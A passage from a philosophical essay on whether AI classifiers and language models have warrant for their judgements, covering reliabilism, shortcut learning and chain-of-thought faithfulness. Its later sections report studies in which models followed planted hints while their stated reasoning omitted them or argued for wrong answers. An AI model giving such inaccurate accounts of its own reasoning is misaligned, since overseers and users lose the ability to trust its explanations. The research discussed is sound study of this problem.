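Arithmetic, the case Jenkins cared about most, may be the easiest for a text-trained system. Schechter complains that Jenkins never makes clear what it means for sensory input to have arithmetical structure. If input has this structure whenever it contains separate items that can be counted, then text has it too. Seven tokens followed by five more make twelve, whatever the words mean and whoever wrote them. The model receives this structure directly, so its number concepts could be accurate because of its own input, which could never be true of its concept of a monotreme.

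## Warrant from the reliability of the process

A system can have a good concept of a monotreme and still apply it by guesswork. Externalist accounts distinguish a warranted judgement from a guess by how the judgement came about, so we can apply these accounts to a learned system without first deciding whether a neural network can understand a reason.

### A model that looks for Australia

Suppose a model reads short descriptions of animals and classifies each animal as a monotreme or not. It learned a single rule in training: it outputs "monotreme" if the description mentions Australia and "not a monotreme" otherwise. Its engineers test it on 1,000 descriptions.

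| | Mentions Australia | Does not mention Australia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotremes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other animals | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All animals | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The model gets 95 + 855 = 950 answers right, an accuracy of 95 per cent, but that is only five percentage points better than a model that never answered "monotreme", which would score 90 per cent. When the model answers "monotreme", it is right 95 times out of 140, or 68 per cent of the time.

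The engineers then collect another 1,000 descriptions, 100 of them again of monotremes, but every description now mentions Australia. The model calls every animal a monotreme and is right 10 per cent of the time, although the model has not changed.

The first set includes a description of an echidna, a spiny animal from Australia that lays a single egg and feeds its young on milk. The model correctly classifies it as a monotreme. Whether this judgement also has warrant depends on which externalist account we accept.

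### Reliable processes

Goldman (1979) gave process reliabilism its classic form in *What Is Justified Belief?* by asking what bad ways of forming beliefs have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to the truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it. A process, in his sense, is an operation that turns inputs into outputs, as perception turns what we see into beliefs about it. Justification comes in degrees. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it far away, because people make fewer mistakes about things they have seen well.

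Memory and reasoning need a separate clause because they start from existing beliefs, and even perfect reasoning can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. Goldman requires these processes to be conditionally reliable, meaning that they mostly produce true beliefs when their input beliefs are true, and he requires the input beliefs to be justified. A belief's justification therefore depends on its whole history, although the believer need not remember it. Someone who has forgotten why they believe that Lincoln was born in 1809 can still be justified in believing it.

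Reliabilism fits neural networks well because their weights contain no list of the texts that shaped them. For a network's answer to be justified, the computation behind it must usually produce true answers, and whatever the computation relies on must have a sound origin. The network need not have any view about its own reliability. Goldman considered requiring such a view but decided against it, partly because animals and young children would fail the requirement.

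Goldman did add a different condition, which is that a belief loses its justification if the believer has another reliable process available that would have led them to drop it. Suppose Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. Jones ignores them and goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman thinks these beliefs are not justified, because Jones could have used what his parents told him and would then have given the beliefs up. Thinking through evidence one already has counts as an available process, but gathering new evidence generally does not.

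Many language models can state that monotremes lay eggs. If such a model followed the Australia rule and called a kangaroo a monotreme, despite a description that mentioned live young, it would have had the means to avoid the mistake. The added condition removes any warrant for that verdict, but it doesn't affect the echidna verdict, because thinking about eggs would only have confirmed it. So we still have to decide whether the process behind the echidna verdict was reliable, and the tests gave figures of 95, 68 and 10 per cent.

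### Which process, over which cases

Goldman noticed this difficulty, and *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) turned it into the best-known objection to his theory. In the paper's example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate. But these events belong to countless types, such as seeing, identifying trees by their leaves, and forming a belief indoors, and some of these types are much more reliable than others. Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

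Conee and Feldman set three conditions on an answer to the generality problem. It must follow from a general principle, not from picking a convenient process type for each case. It must give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. It must also explain justification by reliability, without bringing in another standard, such as good evidence, under a different name.

The echidna verdict belongs to the type "classifying animals from descriptions", which was right 95 per cent of the time in the first test. It also belongs to the types "calling an animal a monotreme because its description mentions Australia", which was right 68 per cent of the time, and "calling an echidna a monotreme", which is always right.

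After choosing a type, we would still have to decide which cases to count. Conee and Feldman adopt the philosopher William Alston's suggestion that a process is reliable if it would yield mostly truths in a wide range of situations of the kind we typically encounter. For a trained model, "typically" could refer to the training data, the test data or wherever someone uses the model next. Even a change in how common monotremes are makes a large difference. Suppose 100 of 10,000 descriptions are of monotremes, and the mention of Australia is as good a clue as in the first test. The model will correctly identify 95 monotremes but will also label 495 other animals as monotremes. Its overall accuracy is still 95 per cent, but only 16 per cent of the animals it labels as monotremes are monotremes.

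Conee and Feldman object to choosing the narrowest type, which includes only cases with exactly the same causes, because an unjustified belief can belong to a perfectly reliable narrow type. In their example, Smith recognises an elm by the distinctive notches round the edge of a leaf. Jones counts the notches and divides by six, his "tree number". He gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm, because he has decided that nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have this pattern of notches, so both narrow types are perfectly reliable, yet only Smith's belief is justified. Similarly, if a museum stamped a certain code on all its descriptions of monotremes and nowhere else, a model that relied only on the code would always classify that museum's animals correctly.

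The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reviews several more sophisticated answers from later reliabilists. Jack Lyons identifies the process with the complete procedure by which the mind handles the information, together with conditions, such as lighting, that affect how well the procedure works. His account may be easier to apply to networks than to people, because researchers can intervene on a network's internal activity. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) explains that they may need to, because different rules can produce the same answers. A network that tells cats from dogs might use the ears or the pupils, and if cats in the test pictures always have both pointed ears and slitted pupils, its answers fit either rule. Researchers can find out more by locating the structure that causes the answers and changing it. In a study that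 Budding describes, Meng and colleagues edited a model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to place the tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

We know the Australia model's whole procedure, but this does not tell us which set of descriptions to use. James Beebe proposes dividing the cases in which the procedure operates until no further division changes its success rate. If we divide the 140 positive verdicts by whether the animal lays eggs, the model is right about every animal that does and wrong about all the others. The echidna verdict now belongs to a perfectly reliable class, but only because it is true. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson raised this kind of objection, arguing that Beebe's proposal either fails to select a single type or makes reliability the same as truth.

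Olsson's own answer relies on how people ordinarily describe processes. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, nearly everyone named objects at the same middle level, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". Olsson expects similar agreement about ways of forming beliefs, and Martin Jönsson found some when he showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions. But if we asked how the model classified the echidna, most people would probably say that it read the description. That answer picks out the broadest type, whose rate of 95 per cent hides the problem.

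Goldman later argued that we can often tell that a process is reliable without being able to specify it. His example is Geraldine, who sinks over 80 per cent of her basketball shots at the local gym. A friend who watches her can conclude that she has a reliable technique, even if he can't describe it. His conclusion is right for the gym, but what he saw there does not show how she would do outdoors in a strong wind. Similarly, the engineers who saw only the first test could not tell from it how the system would do under different conditions.

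The same description of an echidna could appear in both test sets, and nothing in the description shows which set to count it in. Reliability seems to be a relation between a process and a range of cases, so a claim that a model is reliable is incomplete until someone names the range. Even so, not every verdict is arbitrary. The 95 per cent figure comes mostly from correct answers about animals that are not monotremes. Among answers that apply the concept, the rule is right at most 68 per cent of the time, which is a poor basis for warrant.

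### Shortcuts in real networks

Researchers call a rule like the Australia rule a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos and colleagues, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Budding describes an example that Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019. An image model correctly labelled pictures of horses because of a watermark that appeared on the horse pictures it had learned from. The tests had not revealed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection.

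The best-known medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* by Zech and colleagues (2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from one or two of the sources, then tested them on new images from the same sources and on images from elsewhere.

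The area under the curve is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen scan without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A network trained on scans from both the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new scans from those two sources, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Networks did significantly worse on scans from outside hospitals in three out of five comparisons.

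Differences between the hospitals help explain why. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health, so a scan's source was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the source over 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking the combined scans by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia more common in the scans from one hospital than in those from the other, networks improved on new scans from those two hospitals but not on scans from Indiana.

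These results show that a test on new scans from the same hospitals could not distinguish a network that detects pneumonia from one that relies partly on recognising scans from Mount Sinai. They do not show how much of the original network's score came from recognising the hospital, because scans from Indiana may have been harder for other reasons, such as different equipment or different habits in writing the reports that supplied the labels.

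Later work found the same problem in networks newer than those of 2018. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that they relied on features such as text markers and the patient's position, and that they did much worse at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied networks that used signs of a patient's age, race or sex as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Correcting for this made the networks fairer on data like their training data, but often not on data from other hospitals.

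Goldman's discussion of wishful thinking is relevant to such tests. He imagined a benevolent demon who arranges the world so that whatever people wish for comes true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable, but it hardly seems to justify anyone's beliefs. One of his replies was to judge a process only by how it performs in environments that nobody has arranged to fit the beliefs. The people who collected the horse pictures did not intend the watermark as a clue, so his reply does not strictly cover this case. But the collection, like the demon, made a bad method succeed.

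### Whether the judgement could easily have been false

Reliabilists ask how often a process succeeds over many cases. Other externalists consider the particular judgement and what could easily have happened instead. A judgement is safe if the judge could not easily have made it falsely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as the main defenders of the view that knowledge requires safety. In its simplest form, the condition is that if the judge were to believe p, p would be true.

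Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet. An echidna could not easily have failed to be a monotreme, so the model is right in any similar situation in which it calls this animal a monotreme. The same is true of a pupil who guesses. Defenders of safety therefore often also consider other beliefs that the judge could easily have formed in the same way. If the next description had been of an Australian wombat, the model would have called it a monotreme too. Nearly a third of the model's positive verdicts in the first test are wrong, so its echidna verdict is unsafe, despite its overall accuracy of 95 per cent.

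Because chatbots sample their words, "could easily have" has a fairly literal meaning for them. Suppose a chatbot says the echidna is a monotreme nine times out of ten and denies it the tenth time. When it gives the right answer, it could easily have given the wrong one to the same question. Its answer is safe only if it would also answer correctly when sampled again, when the question is reworded, and when asked about another animal that the user might well have chosen.

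This makes safety more useful than average accuracy for assessing a single answer, but it does not avoid the generality problem. We still need to know what counts as forming a belief in the same way and which animals might well come up. The animals depend on the place, since a wombat is much more likely to come up at a wildlife park in Tasmania than at a farm in Scotland.

### Proper function and entitlement

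A process can also be reliable by accident. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion and knowledge, imagined someone with a brain lesion that causes many strange beliefs, most of them false. One of these is the belief that they have a brain lesion. The person has no evidence for it, but anyone with this lesion will believe it, and they will be right. Plantinga denied that such a belief is knowledge. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he proposed that a belief has warrant if it meets these conditions:

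- The faculties that produce it are working properly.
- They are working in the kind of environment for which they were designed.
- The part of their design that produces the belief aims at truth, and not at comfort or survival, for example.
- The design is a good one, so that beliefs formed in this way are very likely to be true.

Plantinga thought that God designed our faculties, but many philosophers who accept a similar theory appeal to evolution instead. A trained network's design could be what its engineers intended or what its training favoured. The engineers wanted it to classify animals by how they reproduce, so the Australia rule is a fault by their standard. If the design is instead whatever training favoured, which was matching the labels, the rule is working properly but is not good enough. The echidna verdict lacks warrant either way. A language model raises a further problem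 about the design's aim, because the first stage of training rewards likely text rather than true text.

The condition about the environment is the most useful one for learned systems. A birdwatcher in Britain can recognise a robin by its red breast. The same habit would lead them to mistake a larger thrush for a robin in North America, but they can still know a robin at home. Suppose that in the model's training and first test, every description of a monotreme had mentioned Australia and no other description had. The rule of looking for Australia would always have worked there, and it might have given the model's verdicts warrant in Plantinga's sense. The model would lose this warrant if someone used it on descriptions that all mention Australia. Depending on a local clue is not always a mistake, but someone has to notice when the model is used where the clue doesn't work.

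Tyler Burge uses "entitlement" for warrant that a judge can have without understanding it or being able to state it, and "justification" for warrant from reasons that the judge can access. *Perceptual Entitlement* (2003) argues that perception entitles us to beliefs because it is reliable in the normal environment that gave our perceptual states their content. On this view, someone deceived by a demon's perfect illusions keeps this entitlement, because their perception is still of a kind that is reliable in normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Graham's account, which explains entitlement by proper function and also appeals to normal conditions.

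These accounts can disagree with Plantinga's about a model in a new setting. If the Australia rule had worked perfectly in training, and we took the training environment as normal, the model might still be entitled to its later mistaken judgments about kangaroos, as the demon's victim is to its beliefs. Plantinga's theory gives those judgments no warrant, because the environment is wrong. His answer is more helpful for deciding whether to rely on the model, although Burge's may more fairly assess how well a judge has used the means it has. Burge's account also makes entitlement depend on what gave the model's internal state its content. If training linked that state only to the word "Australia", it may never have been about monotremes.

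### Norman the clairvoyant

The most famous objection to externalism comes from Laurence BonJour (1980). In his example, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence that such powers exist or that he has one. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or feeling. BonJour thinks that Norman isn't justified, since from his own point of view the belief comes from nowhere. A network would be in much the same position if it detected a disease from patterns that no doctor could see in the scans and had no record of its own successes.

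The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies. In one, Goldman proposes that people decide whether to call a belief justified by consulting mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles the processes on the unreliable list, so they reject Norman's belief even when a philosopher tells them that his power works. This plausibly explains our reaction, and it would also explain why doctors might distrust a new diagnostic network and then accept it after some years of good results. But the network may not have changed in those years, so the reply is more about when people grant justification than about whether the network's verdicts had warrant.

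Lyons replies by adding a condition to reliability. A belief that does not come from inference must come from a "primal system", such as vision, whose workings are closed to introspection and which developed through learning together with innate constraints. He suggests that we imagine Norman's power as coming from something like radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank. A trained network comes closer than Norman to meeting this condition, because it acquired its ability by learning, and the structure its engineers gave it acts somewhat like innate constraints. The Australia rule could meet the condition in the same way, so warrant still depends mostly on reliability.

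Goldman also suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified but loses that justification because Norman has grounds to doubt it. He could have reflected that people generally aren't clairvoyant. Oddly, this reply favors a network that only labels scans. Because the network can't reflect on its abilities, it has no grounds for doubt, so its labels keep the justification that Norman's belief loses.

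That result may be acceptable. We blame Norman because he can ask where his belief came from and doesn't, but we don't blame a dog for failing to ask why it trusts its nose. The objection is therefore stronger against a language model that can discuss its own errors than against a simple classifier. It is also compatible with Robert Brandom's view that reliability matters to knowledge but cannot by itself make a response a use of a concept.

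### Whether training passes on the warrant of testimony

Most people's warrant for calling the echidna a monotreme comes from what others told them. Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) explains how they can have this warrant without checking the speaker's track record. Burge argues that we are entitled to accept what we understand and are told is true, unless we have stronger reasons not to. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is, other things being equal, a guide to the truth. He compares testimony with memory, which preserves the earlier steps of a long proof without giving us new reasons for them. Testimony can pass a claim from one person to another in a similar way.

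A hearer may be entitled to accept a claim, and reasonable in doing so, but will not gain knowledge from it in this way if the speaker had no warrant for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg holds that the hearer's justification also depends on the speaker. He imagines a speaker whose observation falls just short of justifying a belief. A hearer who handles the report perfectly still ends up with an unjustified belief because of what went wrong in the speaker's mind.

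Training resembles testimony on a large scale in that a model's outputs about echidnas depend on what zoologists observed. But Burge's principle covers claims that someone presents as true to a hearer who understands them. Training text includes novels, jokes, exam questions and lies, and the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting all of them. A model can learn from context that a fairy tale differs from a zoology book, but it does not receive the book as a set of claims to accept.

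Training also responds to how often people say something. If one careful study says that an animal lays eggs and a thousand websites copy an old mistake, training a model to predict text favours the mistake. A sensible reader who knew that the websites had copied one another would treat them as a single source. People can partly correct for this by selecting good texts and rewarding accurate answers, so training may pass on warrant better for subjects where they have done so.

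Each additional step can make a process less reliable. Goldman acknowledged in a note that a series of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable as a whole. Suppose a fact passes from an observer to a textbook, then to a website, a model and an answer. If each of these four steps preserves the truth 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and never cancel out, the whole chain preserves it only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). Using several chains would help if they were independent, which copies of one website are not.

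*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) develops a theory that combines internalist and externalist warrant and examines how human groups distribute warrant among their members. The theory suits the word "monotreme", whose users depend on zoologists for reasons they could not give themselves. A model that learned from their writing could belong to such a group, but only as long as some members keep looking at the animals and correcting the text.

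Testimony in the training data can at most support general judgements. To classify a particular animal, a text-only model must also use the right parts of the description it receives. The Australia model received a description that mentioned an egg and milk, but it used neither detail.

Whether a reader can gain knowledge from the model's answer is a separate question about testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, which present-day AI systems probably do not. He suggests treating a system as if it were a human testifier when this helps us decide how far to rely on it. An example from Jennifer Lackey suggests that a reader could learn from such a system. A teacher who does not believe in evolution teaches it accurately from good sources, and her pupils gain knowledge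 that she lacks. If Lackey is right, a reader might likewise learn from a reliable model that echidnas lay eggs, even if the model believes nothing. But the reader's knowledge would not show that the model had any.

### Accounts written for machines

Some philosophers and computer scientists have adapted these theories to machines. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) works out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a language model. The definitions treat knowledge as true belief, justified true belief, a basic state that we cannot analyse into belief and something else, true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, or whatever enables correct predictions. The paper also reports a survey that asked about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists which definitions they preferred and whether a language model can know anything.

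Whether the Australia model has knowledge depends on the definition. If knowledge were only true belief, and if the model's outputs counted as beliefs, it would have knowledge in all 95 of its correct positive verdicts. If knowledge were whatever enables correct predictions, the model might have some in the first test and almost none in the second. If knowledge required justification or virtue, the model would probably have none in either test. Surveying which definition people prefer can help them avoid misunderstanding each other, but it can't establish whether the Australia rule gives the echidna verdict any warrant.

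In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations whose calculations are too long and complex for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that a person can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world. They can also test whether the results stay stable when the model's assumptions change, look at the record of successes and failures of similar methods, and draw on expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the approach to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

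This theory avoids the question of whether the machine has beliefs, because the belief that needs justification is the user's. For the same reason, it explains when people may rely on a system but not whether the system's own judgements have warrant. It helps most when people use the four kinds of evidence together. The Australia model would do well if we compared its answers with the world on only the first 1,000 descriptions. But removing the word "Australia" from a description of an echidna would expose the model's rule at once, and a zoologist who read its mistakes would soon suspect it. A good track record is weaker evidence, because it comes from the places where people have used the system. A pneumonia network could succeed for years at Mount Sinai and still do badly in Indiana.

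## Warrant from reasons the judge can give

A zoologist asked why the echidna is a monotreme can point to its eggs and its milk. A pneumonia network cannot give such reasons for its diagnoses, however good its record. This matters to internalists, who hold that a judgement has warrant only if the judge has access to reasons for it and can cite them. Norman's clairvoyance makes internalism attractive, but his case doesn't settle how much a judge has to know. Wilfrid Sellars set a demanding standard, even for judgements that hardly seem to need reasons, such as that a necktie is green.

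### The necktie shop

Sellars (1956), in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, tells the story of John, who keeps a necktie shop with new electric lights. John says that a necktie is green, but his friend Jim takes him outside, where it is plainly blue. John suggests that it was green indoors, and that electricity may change the colour of neckties and daylight may change it back. Jim answers that this would be a strange kind of change. John eventually learns to say, under the electric lights, that the necktie only looks green.

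Before the lights came, John called green things green and blue things blue, and we can suppose that he was nearly always right. A reliabilist could credit him with knowledge. Sellars would not, because John did not know that his success depended on the light. In a passage Millikan quotes in *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, Sellars requires that a speaker respond to green things with "This is green" in the right conditions, and also know that conditions of this sort are right for telling a colour by looking. Someone who knows this can justify the report that a necktie is green by saying that it looked green in daylight and that daylight is a good light for judging colours. The report then has a place in what Sellars called "the logical space of reasons".

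The requirement looks more reasonable for MONOTREME than for GREEN. A visitor who watches an echidna in good daylight can see that it has spines but not whether it lays eggs. A visitor who knows this will rely on the sign by the fence, or on what they remember about echidnas, and can explain why. The model that used the word "Australia" as a clue had no way to detect when that clue was worthless.

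### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, often begins with a question that Wanderer quotes in *Parrots*. He asks how a human observer differs from a parrot that squawks "that's red" at red things, if both make the same noise in the same circumstances. Both have a reliable disposition to respond to red things, and Brandom thinks that nobody could know by observation that something is red without one. But many things have reliable dispositions to respond and know nothing. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and thermostats and land mines respond reliably to what happens around them.

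The observer, unlike the parrot, understands what follows from "red". A red necktie is coloured and not green, and a scarlet one is red. Brandom (2018) holds that a claim can both serve as a reason and need one, but the parrot neither uses its squawk as a reason nor needs a reason for it.

Brandom's condition applies to using a concept at all, so a system must meet it before the question of warrant arises. The pneumonia network fails it because it attaches a label to a scan and infers nothing from the label about what is wrong with the patient or what might help. A language model is much less like the parrot because it can usually supply either the premises or the conclusion of a simple argument about monotremes.

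Brandom accepts the reliabilist claim that a person can sometimes know something without being able to justify it, as people who sort day-old chicks by sex may do when they cannot say what they are looking for. But he denies that all knowledge could be like this. The sorters' verdicts are judgements about chicks only because people use MALE and FEMALE in much other reasoning. He also points out that anyone who calls a sorter reliable endorses an inference from "she says it's male" to "it's male". So the person who relies on the sorter has a reason for the verdict, even if the sorter cannot give one. The same is true of an engineer who trusts a pneumonia network.

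### A regress, and Millikan's way out

To know that daylight is good for judging colours, John must have noticed that things show their colours in daylight, which he could hardly do without colour concepts. If he needs the knowledge to have the concepts, it seems he can never acquire either. Sellars concluded that nobody can have the concept GREEN without a whole battery of other concepts. A child's first correct responses to green things need not express knowledge when they happen. Once the child knows about light and colour, the child can use memories of those early responses as evidence that daylight is good for judging colours.

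McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars’s essay called “Empiricism and the philosophy of mind”?*, explains that Sellars was attacking traditional empiricism, the view that experience gives us knowledge that presupposes no other empirical knowledge and can therefore serve as a foundation for the rest. If there is no such foundation, it is no objection that knowing the colour of a necktie depends on knowing something about light.

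Millikan, an American philosopher who treats the mind as part of nature, thinks the regress comes from confusing making a concept adequate with justifying the judgements that use it. In her view, people can learn to use their eyes properly without knowing which conditions suit the eyes, just as they can breathe properly without knowing which atmospheric conditions suit breathing. Most people who buy a thermometer know nothing about how it works, yet their concept of temperature is as well grounded as a scientist's. People improve their concepts through practice, chiefly by finding that different ways of judging the same thing agree. Millikan finds Jim's argument in the necktie shop rather weak, since he only calls the change odd. A better argument is that no other way of observing the supposed change reveals it, and John could use that argument without any theory of light.

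Millikan's reply works for concepts, but Sellars's demand for reasons still applies to judgements. As she notes, he was mainly concerned with when a report expresses knowledge. A system might therefore acquire an adequate concept of a monotreme without being able to justify any use of it, and its judgement about the echidna would still lack the kind of warrant Sellars had in mind.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

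Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, and any chatbot will give reasons on request. These reasons seem to meet this demand, but they may not have influenced the answer.

A stated reason is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for this:

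- The steps must matter. If we could replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, it was irrelevant.
- The answer must depend on the steps and not on some other factor that they cover up.
- The steps must include every important cause.
- The steps must follow proper standards of reasoning, though Barez and colleagues do not apply this strictly, since a model may reason badly and report it accurately.

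Experimenters usually do not know what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They wrote prompts in which the correct option had the same letter in every example question, and the models often chose that letter for a new question when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks, and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern. The models produced detailed arguments for the wrong options instead.

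Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two newer models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hint for brevity. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

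Young then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this share better than its size did.

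A model's thinking text can also mention a hint that its answer leaves out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared models' thinking text with their answers to users in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer in 55.4 per cent of these cases, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. A user who reads only the answer would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

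The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Following a hint can also be reasonable, but giving a different reason afterwards is a fault. For example, one kind of hint is a professor's opinion, which a person who knew no better would have some reason to accept.

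Hint experiments look for causes that the reasoning omits. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tests whether the written steps affect the answer. Models had to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion weights, gave the answer that followed from the altered step 16 to 18 per cent of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Without written steps, even the capable models did no better than chance (1 in 24) once there were four or more swaps. On this task, the larger models' stated reasoning produced their answers.

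Calling the echidna a monotreme is a different kind of task, because a model can recall the answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares the same models across languages and reports that they depended more on their written reasoning in languages with fewer resources, such as training text, where recall is presumably harder. This was true of questions that mainly test knowledge but not of those that mainly test reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a related finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. So when a model answers an English question about echidnas, its remarks about eggs and milk may well play little part in producing the answer.

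We can test a reason by changing the question. If a model gives the egg as the reason for its verdict, we can delete the egg from the description and see whether the verdict changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates tests of this kind. In one test, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 out of 30 attempts. When the investigators renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of such edits on their own answers, and the predictions improved on new cases too. Training the models to explain their answers gave mixed results.

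### Good reasons that did no work

An unfaithful reason can still be a good one. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation worked somewhat like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked for its method, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. This description of the computation was wrong, but adding the digits and carrying the one does prove that the sum is 95. Similarly, laying eggs and producing milk are excellent reasons for calling the echidna a monotreme, even if the word "Australia" produced the verdict.

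Faithful reasons can also be bad. Xin's larger models followed the altered steps faithfully to wrong answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no link between unfaithfulness and correctness that held across models and sets of questions. Unfaithfulness in the final answer did correlate with uncertainty, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. A model that was less sure of its answer tended to depend more on steps that didn't support it.

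Philosophers distinguish between having good reasons for a judgement and making the judgement because of them. Being able to produce a good argument after the fact is too weak a requirement for warrant, though it arguably satisfies Sellars's phrase "being able to justify what one says". Turpin's models could argue for whatever letter they had picked, and a judge who can justify any answer has no more warrant for true answers than for false ones.

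The stated reason need not have caused the judgement in the first place. Suppose a pupil picks "echidna" blindly and then remembers reading that echidnas lay eggs. The pupil now holds the answer for a good reason. That reason must now support the judgement, so that the pupil would drop the answer if persuaded that echidnas bear live young. We can test a model the same way by editing the description or challenging the reason.

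This version of the demand seems the right one, but it is no longer purely internalist, because whether a judge's reasons control its judgements is a fact about how the judge works. The judge cannot establish this by citing more reasons, since those might not control its judgements either.

Readers have less cause to worry about this. Someone who reads in a model's output that echidnas lay eggs can check it in a zoology book and then have good warrant for calling them monotremes, regardless of what happened inside the model.

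### Undertaking and withdrawing a commitment

For Brandom, giving a reason is a move in a social practice, and each move changes the speaker's standing with other people. These experiments do not measure that change. Suppose a zoology student claims that the echidna is a monotreme. She commits herself to the claim and to what follows from it, such as that echidnas lay eggs. She is entitled to the claim if she can back it up or refer a challenger to someone who can. If a classmate produces good evidence that echidnas bear live young, she has to rebut the evidence or withdraw the claim. If she withdraws it, she also has to give up whatever depended on it, such as the claim that the platypus is not the only living monotreme, and other people can no longer rely on her word that the echidna is a monotreme.

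Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to a short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested it by moving the discussion into morally loaded terms and by stipulating an empirical finding that conflicted with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". One answer from one model is weak evidence, and people don't always cleanly own their withdrawals in arguments either.

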